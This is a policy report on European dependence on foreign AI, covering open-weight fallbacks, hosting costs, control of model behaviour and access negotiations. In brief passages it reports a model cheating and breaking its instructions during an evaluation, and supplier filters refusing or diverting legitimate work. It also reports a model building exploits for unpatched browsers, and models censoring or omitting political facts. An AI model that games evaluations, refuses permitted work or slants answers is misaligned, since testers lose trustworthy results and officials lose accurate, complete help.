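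DeepL and Lovable should count as different kinds of evidence. If Amazon stopped serving DeepL, DeepL would need new machines and its service might be slower for months, but it would still have its models. If Anthropic and Google cut off Lovable, it would have to find another model and rebuild much of its product. A government buying from DeepL should mainly ask where its texts go. Before buying from Lovable, it should also ask what the product can do without its current models.

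Kaltheuner and Saari's argument is more convincing for private companies than for ministries. A start-up that sells worldwide needs a worldwide cloud, but a German tax office needs fast answers only in Germany. It can also require in its tender that the model run on a European provider's machines. In July 2026 a speaker in the Assemblée nationale put French public bodies' spending on non-European suppliers at €1.5 billion. A tenth of that, shifted to European suppliers, would equal everything the state promised to Andromède, and it would pay for services that public bodies had chosen to use.

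### The case for building on foreign models

Many European business leaders doubt that Europe needs its own frontier model. They would rather let American companies pay the enormous cost of training and use the resulting models in factories, hospitals and offices. A company that helps a machine maker find faults sooner can be profitable whoever trained the model. Booking.com, founded in Amsterdam, became one of the largest travel companies without owning the internet's infrastructure. Applications also take less capital to develop than frontier models, which suits European investors.

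Kaltheuner and Saari see nothing wrong with building on existing models, but they object to treating it as a route to independence. An application company may earn good money while its supplier sets its costs, changes the model's behaviour and learns from its customers which products sell. They cite Spotify, which has fought Apple for years over App Store terms. Spotify is also evidence against their view, since it has remained a large European company throughout.

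A newer version of the proposal relies on bargaining. American developers would supply the models and European manufacturers the industrial data and know-how, with the data kept on local machines and the profits shared. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, thinks the manufacturers would soon lose their leverage. To be useful, a model would need access to a manufacturer's designs, prices, contracts and correspondence. Once its factory depended on the model, the manufacturer would have no alternative, and no contract could protect its share of the profits for long.

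This depends on how hard it would be to leave the supplier. Caffarra also points out that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have come much closer to the American frontier and that European companies are adopting them. A manufacturer that has tested one of these models on its own data has an alternative, and its American supplier would know that. The manufacturer would have much less leverage if it had spent five years adapting every machine to one closed model.

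The case for applications is strongest for a government's ordinary work, such as explaining a town's planning rules in plain language, and much weaker for work that needs a frontier model. If the US government withdrew the underlying model, the European company selling the application and its customers would both lose access.

### Which of Andromède's mistakes are returning

European governments are again dividing their money. OpenEuroLLM's budget is smaller than the state's stake in Cloudwatt and is split among 20 organisations, and the gigafactory plan includes several sites in competing countries. Dividing money does more harm to the training of a single large model than to research whose results are published. Two half-sized computers in different countries cannot easily replace one full-sized computer, but a team in Prague can use what a team in Helsinki has published.

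Governments have only partly addressed the lack of committed public customers. The French duty to use qualified clouds and the draft Act's credit for European models may bring in orders, but developers can't tell from either how much a government will buy. Framework agreements like Mistral's could give them a figure to plan on if they included a minimum order, though the ministry should then be free to leave if the models fall too far behind.

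European models still trail their rivals at the frontier, but a European cloud can download a strong open-weight model that someone else has trained and compete on price, service and legal protection. In this respect, trailing is less of a handicap than it was for Cloudwatt, which had to build its own range of services before customers would consider leaving Amazon. Open-weight models help European hosts more than European developers, who have to compete with the same free models.

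Governments have been more cautious about creating companies from scratch. Mistral had working models and private investors before it became a symbol of European sovereignty, so the state can buy from it without having to keep it in business, which is an improvement on 2012.

Obsolescence is also a bigger risk for AI programmes than it was for Andromède. A virtual server from 2014 could still run a town's website in 2019, but a model can fall behind within a year or two, as IONOS's did. A public programme that spends three years choosing partners, building a data centre and training a model may deliver one that ministries no longer want. Governments could reduce this risk by paying for results. A group of ministries might promise to spend a fixed sum each year on whichever European-hosted models pass its tests, and repeat the tests as new models appear. Developers and cloud providers would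 then have a reason to keep improving, and the ministries would not be tied to a model chosen years earlier.

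## Running open software and open-weight models

A government can also depend less on a foreign supplier by running software that the supplier cannot withdraw. The northern German state of Schleswig-Holstein is replacing Microsoft's programs with open-source software, which anyone may read, change and keep using without the maker's permission. Open-weight models give a ministry some of this freedom, but they are harder to inspect and repair than an office program, and the best ones need expensive hardware.

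### Schleswig-Holstein leaves Microsoft Office

According to Schleswig-Holstein's presentation of its strategy, the state parliament backed open-source software in 2020. In 2024 the government decided to introduce LibreOffice, a free office package, throughout the administration. Dirk Schrödter (2024), the minister in charge, planned to switch 30,000 workplaces by autumn 2025, when Microsoft would stop supporting Office 2016.

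Schleswig-Holstein installed LibreOffice before it removed Microsoft Office. All of the state's nearly 30,000 workplaces already had LibreOffice when the German computer magazine c't (2025) described the plan to remove Microsoft Office from 70% of them by October. The DropTimes' *Schleswig-Holstein Advances Open-Source Migration Across State IT* reports that nearly 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration used LibreOffice by December 2025. The rest of those workplaces still needed Microsoft's programs for specialised applications, according to It's FOSS's *Hurray! This German State Decides to Save €15 Million Each Year*.

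Schleswig-Holstein chose Open-Xchange for email, whose maker counts 220 million users worldwide, according to a paper submitted to the state parliament. The state could therefore adopt a widely used product, unlike Cloudwatt's customers, who had to accept a new and incomplete one.

Replacing Windows is taking longer. In September, heise online (2026) reported that more than 200 employees of the State Chancellery had moved to Linux, an open-source operating system. According to *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig* (Niemeyer, 2026), the state wants to convert 60,000 computers, so most of the work probably remains.

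The ministry expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and a similar amount in later years, and to spend €9 million on one-off costs in 2026, according to heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft*. At that rate, the savings would cover the one-off costs in about seven months. But these figures leave out the time staff need to get used to the new programs. If 30,000 employees each lost an hour a month, at an assumed €40 an hour, the loss would be €14.4 million a year, nearly as much as the saving in licence fees.

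Some staff lost functions they relied on. When authorities uninstalled Office in October 2025, most of them also removed OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. A member of the state parliament asked whether anyone had checked who needed it. In its reply, published by the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, the government said it had asked every ministry how it used OneNote and had announced the removal date well in advance. The liberal FDP had already introduced a motion holding the government responsible for the switch. A year later, 49% of state employees viewed the change positively, according to ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026). That is a fairly good result for a change most of them had not asked for, but it hardly suggests the new programs are better to work with.

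*Digitale Unabhängigkeit* (taz, 2026) reports that the neighbouring state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern plans a similar move for more than 50,000 employees. Schleswig-Holstein's experience suggests that a government can leave a dominant supplier within a few years if mature alternatives exist, it replaces one program at a time, and it tolerates exceptions.

### What a government gets with the weights

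A downloaded model is a set of large files. The ministry copies them to its own machines and loads them with a separate program, often open source, that receives requests and returns answers. Neither the files nor the program needs a connection to the developer, so the developer cannot stop the model, read the requests or change the model's behaviour.

The ministry can also adapt the model. A pension office, for example, might collect 3,000 old enquiries with the replies its best officials wrote. For each enquiry, a training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the official's reply more likely. To save computing power, engineers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small file of extra weights. This file works only with the model it was made for, so the office should keep the examples to train a new file when it changes models.

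### What the weights leave out

A programmer who finds a fault in LibreOffice can read the code, correct it and share the correction, but nobody can read a trillion model weights in this way. A ministry can train a model to stop making a particular mistake, but it may not learn why the model made it, and the training may cause new mistakes elsewhere. Most developers of open-weight models also do not publish their training data, so the ministry cannot check what the model learned from or repeat the training without the fault.

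Assurance therefore has to come mainly from testing. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular caught the Chinese model breaking its instructions during an evaluation. Such tests can reveal faults but cannot prove that none remain, and the values a developer trains into a model are even harder to test for.

The developer's safeguards may also be weak. GLM-5.3's predecessor refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In tests by Mistral, GLM-5.3 refused 87% of harmful requests about hacking, so the result depends heavily on the version and the questions. A ministry that offers a chatbot to the public would need its own filter in either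 case, because a developer cannot update the safeguards on a copy it does not control.

A ministry also has no right to the next version of a model. Kaltheuner and Saari point out that only a few laboratories release the largest open-weight models, and that most of these models are not fully open source. Licences also differ. Before Mistral released its newest model, Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the model would come under Mistral's own licence, so a ministry would have to check what that licence allows.

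### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap in days. He uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts older and newer models on one scale. For each open-weight model, he finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and counts the days since it appeared. On 3 December 2026 the best Chinese and American models stood as follows:

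| Open-weight model | Score | Closed model that got there first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Ergo, from Amazon | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |

The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Foreigners lost access to Fable 5 in June because of the American order. Less than six months later, a ministry could download and keep a model with about the same score.

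The gap in days grows by one each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap in points can change faster. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) reports that in October Artificial Analysis expected Kimi to cut the open-weight models' deficit on another of its indexes from 12 points to 3. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that by early December Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models.

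The research group Epoch AI found a longer gap in cybersecurity, after combining the results of several hacking and security tests into one score (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model, scored 160. That put it between two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), so in October it was six to seven months behind. The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

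Epoch AI's estimate also predates the release of Kimi's weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests in which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models try to break into simulated computer networks. Kimi did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released five months before Kimi's weights came out. The institute concluded that the gap in hacking ability had broadly stayed within its July estimate of four to seven months.

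All these figures may make open-weight models look slightly better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public test questions. No developer has seen a ministry's files, so they are more like a private test, and a ministry should probably expect a somewhat larger gap than Raschka's three months.

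Mistral's newest open-weight model, Mistral Large 4, is further behind than Kimi. It scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, just ahead of GLM-5.3 at 40%, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). On the same test, 佘 gives about 66% for both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The testers may have used different set-ups, but that would hardly explain a 25-point difference. When Mistral announced the release in late October, it called Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. That claim was plausible until Moonshot released Kimi's weights about a week later.

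In Mistral's own blind comparison of programming answers, people preferred Mistral Large 4's answers to those of the closed model Opus 5.5 on 22% of the tasks. Mistral Large 4 is still a large step forward for a European developer, and many offices do not need a model that can program as well as Opus 5.5.

### The machines for a trillion weights

Mistral Large 4 has a trillion weights. If the ministry stores each of them in one byte, they fill 1,000 gigabytes. A common type of AI chip has 141 gigabytes of memory:

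1,000 ÷ 141 ≈ 7.1

The ministry therefore needs at least eight chips, which is a full server of the usual size. The model uses only 52 billion of its weights for each token, which saves a lot of computation but no memory, because the next token may need different weights.

Kimi is much larger, with 2.8 trillion weights according to the Korean news article *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* (송, 2026). At one byte per weight, the model would need 20 chips, or three servers.

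Users need memory as well. While a model works on a document, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it does not have to calculate them again. Suppose a model has 60 layers of calculation, and that in each layer it stores 8 pairs of lists with 128 numbers per list, at two bytes per number:

60 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 2 ≈ 246,000 bytes per token

A case file of 20,000 tokens, or roughly 30 pages, would then take up 4.9 gigabytes of memory. Eight chips have 1,128 gigabytes in total. The model's weights take up 1,000 of these, and the remaining 128 can hold at most 26 such files at once. That could serve an office of 2,000 people if only one in a hundred is waiting for an answer at any moment, but there will be a long queue if everyone submits a file at nine in the morning.

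The ministry can make room by rounding the weights so that each takes up less space, a technique called quantisation. At half a byte per weight, the same server could handle about 128 files at once. Stanciuc reports that Mistral offers a quantised version that runs on four newer Nvidia chips. Rounding can make answers worse, so the ministry should test the version it intends to run rather than rely on published scores for the full version.

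Moonshot's prices for access to Kimi give a rough idea of the running cost. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens that a customer sends and $10 per million that the model writes, half the price of Opus 5.5. Summarising a 1,000-token letter in 200 tokens would cost about 0.4 cents, or somewhat more if the model reasons at length first.

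Moonshot can spread the cost of its machines over many customers, while a ministry pays for its server even when nobody is using it. Assuming the server, electricity and staff cost $400,000 a year, the ministry would have to summarise 100 million letters a year to match Moonshot's price, and very few would come close. A ministry should therefore run its own model for confidentiality and independence, not to save money. Several authorities could also share a server, or rent the model from a European host.

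A government that runs its own machines also has to protect them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a test by Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that users had not yet received and built working attacks on six versions, at about $1,000 each. Attackers can presumably do the same with other software, so a ministry that waits until after the weekend to install a security fix may be too late.

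### An open-weight model as a fallback

A ministry might use a closed model for its most demanding work and keep an open-weight model ready in case it loses access. Besides the model files, it needs its own server or a contract that reserves capacity, because after an order like the one in June, many other customers would want to rent chips on the same day.

It also needs to practise the switch. Every few months, staff could turn off the closed model for a working day without warning the officials who use it. They would measure how long the switch takes, how many answers pass the office's usual checks and how long the queue gets at the busiest hour. The exercise would probably also reveal forgotten connections, such as a search tool that accepts requests only from the closed model.

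The fallback will work better if engineers write separate instructions for it. Kaltheuner and Saari note that companies may have to adjust a product to one particular model to get the best performance, but avoid doing so if they want to be able to switch. A ministry could adjust its product for both models, but would have to repeat the work whenever either one changes.

Routine work would suffer least from a switch to an open-weight model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread mainly in repetitive tasks, such as automating office processes. Sorting letters and drafting standard replies are tasks of this kind. Epoch AI gave six models 11 harder tasks from its own work, including short research reports and data tools, and found that the open-weight models struggled even when the task was well defined. A ministry that asks its closed model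 to compare three drafts of a law should expect the fallback to miss more, and should plan for officials to do some of the comparison themselves. A cyber defence team would lose the most, because its model's abilities would be several months out of date.

It may be better to use the open-weight model every day. If it handles the letters all year and the closed model is used only for tasks the open-weight model can't do, the server does not sit idle, the staff know how to run it, and a US government order cutting off the closed model stops only the difficult work. Schleswig-Holstein has a similar arrangement for office software, keeping Microsoft's programs only where specialised applications need them.

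### Chinese models and American chips

Reiners thinks Chinese open-weight models may prove irresistible to Europeans, because they perform comparably to American ones and are much cheaper to run. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, fears that Europe is becoming "a digital colony between two AI empires", as he writes in Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026).

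The two kinds of dependence are not equally dangerous, however. The Chinese government cannot control a copy that runs on an isolated machine in Kiel, though it could stop Chinese companies from releasing new models. By Raschka's figures, a ministry that then had to switch from Kimi to Ergo would fall another three months behind, which most offices would hardly notice. The loss could be more serious if American companies also stopped releasing strong open-weight models, since Mistral would then have little competition and less reason to publish its own.

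Behaviour that a Chinese developer has trained into its model is a greater concern, because isolating the machine does not remove it. In slides from 2026, Schrödter argues that replacing a foreign proprietary product with a European one solves nothing, and that only open source removes the dependence. By that reasoning, an open-weight model from China could be preferable to a closed one from France. The argument is convincing for the risk of a shut-off, but less so for a model that advises on foreign policy or writes security software, because officials could not inspect a Chinese model the way they can inspect LibreOffice. A ministry would have good reason to accept the weaker Mistral model for such work.

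Even with Mistral, the ministry still depends on American hardware. Franzen reports that the company trained Mistral Large 4 in its own European data centres, but on 4,000 Nvidia chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, which leaves about 18% for Europe and everyone else. If an export control stopped new deliveries, a ministry might be unable to replace broken parts or serve more users. A ministry with a single eight-chip server could be unable to run its trillion-weight model after one chip fails, unless it has a spare or a version of the model small enough for the other seven.

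## Who decides how a model behaves

A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own server can keep using it despite an American export order, but the developer has already decided what the model refuses to do and how it describes a disputed border. If the ministry uses a model through an API instead, the developer can also change those choices at any time.

### From training to usage policy

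A model's behaviour is shaped mostly by its training. The model first learns from a large body of text, and the developer then trains it further with examples of good answers or scores for its own attempts. Some developers publish a description of the behaviour they want, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. A ministry can read these documents to see how a model should treat contested political questions, but the model may not fully follow them, and only the developer can change them.

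A supplier can also change a model's behaviour without training it. It can add standing instructions to every request, often without customers seeing them. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Suppliers also use filters, which can block requests and answers or pass them to another model. A usage policy binds the customer by contract but may have no technical effect.

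According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American national security agencies use separate versions of Anthropic's model Claude, called Claude Gov. Their monitoring software records risk scores but cannot interfere with the answers. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic then worked with the government to adapt the service to the agency's work. A European health agency could meet the same refusals, with no guarantee of equally prompt help.

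Who can change the model's behaviour depends on where it runs:

| What shapes behaviour | Foreign API | Closed model hosted by a European operator | Open weights on the ministry's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Developer | Developer at first, then also the ministry |
| Published description | Developer | Developer | Developer, with no effect on the ministry's copy |
| Standing instructions | Supplier and ministry | Operator and ministry | Ministry |
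| Filters | Supplier | Operator or developer, depending on the licence | Ministry |
| Usage policy | Supplier | Developer, through the licence | Developer, through the licence |
| Change of version | Supplier | Operator, while the licence lasts | Ministry |

A closed model can be quite stable once someone other than its developer hosts it. The court found that the copies of Claude on Pentagon systems do not change by themselves, and that Anthropic cannot alter them, shut them down or see the requests sent to them. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before it replaces the old one, which it has to do completely. A European-run cloud could give ministries much the same control if a developer agreed to supply its model.

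### What a cloud certificate tests

SecNumCloud and the assurance levels in the draft Cloud and AI Development Act cover location, ownership and security, so a host could change its model's behaviour and still pass an audit. Auditing behaviour too would be hard, because an auditor needs a written requirement to test against, and nobody has agreed, for example, on how sceptical a summary of an asylum claim should be.

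American certification has the same gap. When Claude received authorisation at FedRAMP's highest level in June 2025, Anthropic's terms already prohibited two military uses. Nine months later the Pentagon called the company a supply-chain risk, partly because of those terms. The certifiers had done their job, which was to establish whether the service could handle sensitive data safely.

### Terms that customers did not choose

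Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 also applied to customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that this overrode existing agreements under which Anthropic kept no data, and that customers could not opt out.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company stores conversations because some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question hoping one will work. Staff normally cannot read the stored conversations, and a small group of approved reviewers may see them only in certain cases, such as when the automated system raises a flag. Even so, a ministry whose confidentiality rules forbid any storage could not use the model.

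Customers got Anthropic to soften its data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models and that Anthropic consulted more than 100 business customers. In September, Anthropic announced a system that stores the monitoring data in cloud space controlled by the customer. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 without data retention.

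Willing's headline is overstated. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* still requires 30 days of retention unless the company has expressly authorised an exception, so Anthropic decides which customers qualify. The storage services Willing lists belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a ministry would still leave a record of its requests with an American company, though it could encrypt the record with its own keys.

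Fable 5's filters also send some requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. As described earlier, Anthropic tightened them to get the June order lifted, and they then caught more harmless programming requests. An average test score can hide the effect. Suppose the stronger model solves 80% of an office's tasks and the weaker one 60%, and the filter diverts 15% of requests:

0.85 × 80% + 0.15 × 60% = 77%

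The office's overall success rate falls by only three percentage points. But if the diverted requests are its security reviews, the success rate on those reviews falls from 80% to 60%. The office can detect this only if it knows which model gave each answer.

Suppliers also decide when to retire a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. It restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, after many of them protested. API customers kept their access throughout, but OpenAI also decides when that access ends. An office that needs four months to test a replacement and gets two months' notice will have to stop work or use a model it hasn't finished testing.

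### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic has also fought with its own government over the company's usage policy. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the remaining restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons and that existing law was not written for surveillance with AI.

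Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use a law covering essential suppliers to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in March.

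The courts disagree about whether this was legal. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She found no evidence that the company could sabotage a deployed model. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

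CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that, on the majority's reading, a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent, and that openly enforcing its own terms may be enough. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court, but the dissenting judge described the consequences similarly. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request.

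In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House told national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's approval. European ministries would like the same protection but have much less power to insist on it. The Pentagon was also able to switch suppliers, and by September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other companies, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026).

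The dispute did not change the model that European customers use, because it concerned a contract for American agencies. But it shows that a developer may resist its government despite serious harm to itself, and that other developers may not. The technology site Built In reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to lift their guardrails for US government users in unclassified settings. A European ministry therefore cannot assume that a supplier will keep its present limits under pressure from Washington.

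### Measuring political slant

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) found clear differences between Chinese and other models on Chinese politics. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions, 100 times each. Many concerned protests and dissidents that Chinese censors suppress. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the others at most 2.8%. DeepSeek, one of the Chinese models, refused about 36% of the questions and answered about 22% completely wrongly, compared with 6% to 10% answered completely wrongly by the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

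The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that censorship explains more of the gap than general weakness does. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove regulation caused the difference. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A newer test, *InfoOps Bench* (2026), found more mixed results. It gave 19 models 50 claims that were critical of China but factually grounded. Ten models handled them almost as readily as other political content, with a drop of less than 10 percentage points. The researchers attributed two Chinese developers' low scores partly to censorship.

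Counting refusals misses some of a model's slant. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek rarely refused outright but often left out or reframed sensitive material. This differs from Pan and Xu's result, so findings evidently depend heavily on the questions and set-up. Omissions are also more dangerous for a ministry than refusals, because an official notices a refusal but may never learn that a summary left out a massacre.

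Western models have leanings too. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages. Each model then rated, in a new conversation, how favourable its description was. The models differed mainly along a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for about 55% of the variation. Western models were relatively positive about people associated with equality, minorities and human rights. The results also depended on the language of the question, so an office that works in French and Arabic should test models in both.

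Buyl and colleagues do not treat any position as neutral, and their results date from late 2024. Describing a politician warmly is also not the same as making a biased decision, but it could still matter in an asylum office, where a model might summarise an applicant's political activities more or less sympathetically depending on the party.

Further training has reduced the Chinese restrictions but probably not removed them. *R1dacted* (2025) traces the censorship in DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 to its weights. Models trained on R1's answers can inherit some of it, so a European product built on such a model may be affected too. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how independent groups trained R1 on factual answers to questions it had avoided. The new versions refused fewer political questions and could still reason well. This is good evidence that further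 training reduces refusals, but the new versions may still leave things out of their answers.

### What the AI Act can change

The EU's AI Act regulates models directly. Since August 2025 developers of new general-purpose models have had to document their training and testing and publish a summary of the training data. They must also tell anyone who builds on a model about its capabilities, its limitations and the usage policy that applies. Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as serious threats to public safety, and report serious incidents. Many open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose such risks.

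The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes, and restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Under the AI Act, a developer must be ready to tell the Commission's AI Office what it designed a model to optimise for and why it made its main design choices. The answers could reveal a good deal about how the model was aligned, but other government bodies that use the model have no right to see them. The Act does not prescribe a political viewpoint, and it does not require developers to give notice before changing a filter or to keep old versions. A modest slant in summaries of asylum files would probably not count as a systemic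 risk. If the Commission withdrew a model from the market, ministries would lose it, just as they would under an American order.

The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. As Constantin points out, a European developer that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract.

### Contracts and a ministry's own tests

A contract can cover much of what the Act leaves out. It can specify a fixed model version and require the supplier to keep it available for two years and give a year's notice before retiring it. It should also let the ministry use the old and new versions side by side for several months. Freezing the version usually fixes only the weights, so the contract needs separate terms for filters, the supplier's standing instructions and data retention. The supplier should label each answer with the model that produced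 it.

These terms would have helped with almost every change described above, but they cannot override an export order. If the supplier broke them, compensation would not restore the model. A large supplier may also offer a small agency only its standard terms.

Contract terms are of little use if the ministry cannot tell that the behaviour has changed, so it needs its own tests. The Pentagon tests new versions of Claude with requests that imitate real work and compares the answers with earlier results and with people's answers. A ministry could do the same with old files, provided it has enough of them. Suppose a model omits an important fact from 5% of summaries and a new version from 9%. With 400 files per version, the standard error, which measures how much such a difference varies by chance, is:

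√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400 + 0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 400) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

The four-point difference is more than twice the standard error, so it is probably real. With only 100 files, the standard error would be 3.6 points, and the ministry could not tell whether the model was worse or the difference was due to chance.

Staff can check a model for slant by changing one detail in a file and keeping the rest identical. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) used this method and found that Chinese models refused the same request more often when it concerned China than when it concerned another country. An asylum office could change the applicant's country or political party and check whether the summary becomes more sceptical. If it found slant in a closed model, the office could complain, adjust its own instructions or switch supplier, but it could not correct the weights.

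### Whom a supplier's limits protect

A ministry with an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing legitimate requests. But the ministry, or anyone else who downloads the model, can also remove its refusals to help with a biological weapon or the surveillance of journalists. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2026 for firm limits on AI abuses, both within democracies and by their enemies. On this view, a foreign supplier's limits can protect Europeans, including from their own governments. The supplier's monitoring for espionage and extortion may also protect European victims, though it requires storing customers' requests.

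Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon support this argument only in part. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare would mostly have protected foreigners, since they are the most likely targets of American weapons. The surveillance ban protected only Americans, and the same policy allowed certain intelligence collection. Europeans also cannot vote on a private company's limits or appeal if it drops them.

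Governments would therefore be wrong to demand models without any limits in the name of sovereignty. They have a good case for exceptions where a filter blocks lawful public work, as one did at the American health agency. A ministry that retrains an open-weight model should test whether it still refuses dangerous requests, and add its own filter if it doesn't.

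## Negotiating guaranteed access

European governments could also ask the US government to promise that it will not cut off their access to American models. They tried this several times in 2026. By December they had gained access to some of the models they wanted, but they had no promise that it would continue.

### A company's promise and a government's

A developer can promise a ministry years of service, but the contract cannot override an American export order. Many contracts also excuse a supplier that stops service because of a government order, so the ministry might not even receive damages.

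Only the US government can promise not to issue such an order, and the form of the promise determines how long it is likely to last. A president can revoke an executive order at any time, and the next president can ignore a political declaration. A treaty would be firmer, but it would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

Washington's promise would not be enough by itself either, because a developer may have its own reasons to refuse a customer. The EU met both obstacles when it sought access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

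### Five months of talks about Mythos

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5. It withheld the model from the public because of its hacking abilities and gave it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. The Decoder reports that 12 American technology companies formed the inner circle and that Anthropic did not name the others. Politico asked eight European national cybersecurity agencies about the model. Only Germany's BSI confirmed it was in talks with Anthropic, and the BSI had not been able to test the model.

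The European Commission had no more success at first. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, reports that four or five meetings had produced nothing by mid-May, and that Washington opposed wider access on security grounds. Some British organisations already had the model. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had a proven record while the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity". OpenAI, by contrast, shared its own cybersecurity model with the AI Office and European governments and businesses.

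Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May to work out terms. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would join Project Glasswing. The next day, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries. They included organisations in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium and Sweden, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*.

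The American order came ten days later. It is unclear whether ENISA had access to the model by then. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, citing Bloomberg, lists the agency among those that lost access, but Agence Europe had reported only an offer, with the terms for secure access still under negotiation. ENISA probably lost the offer of access before it could use the model.

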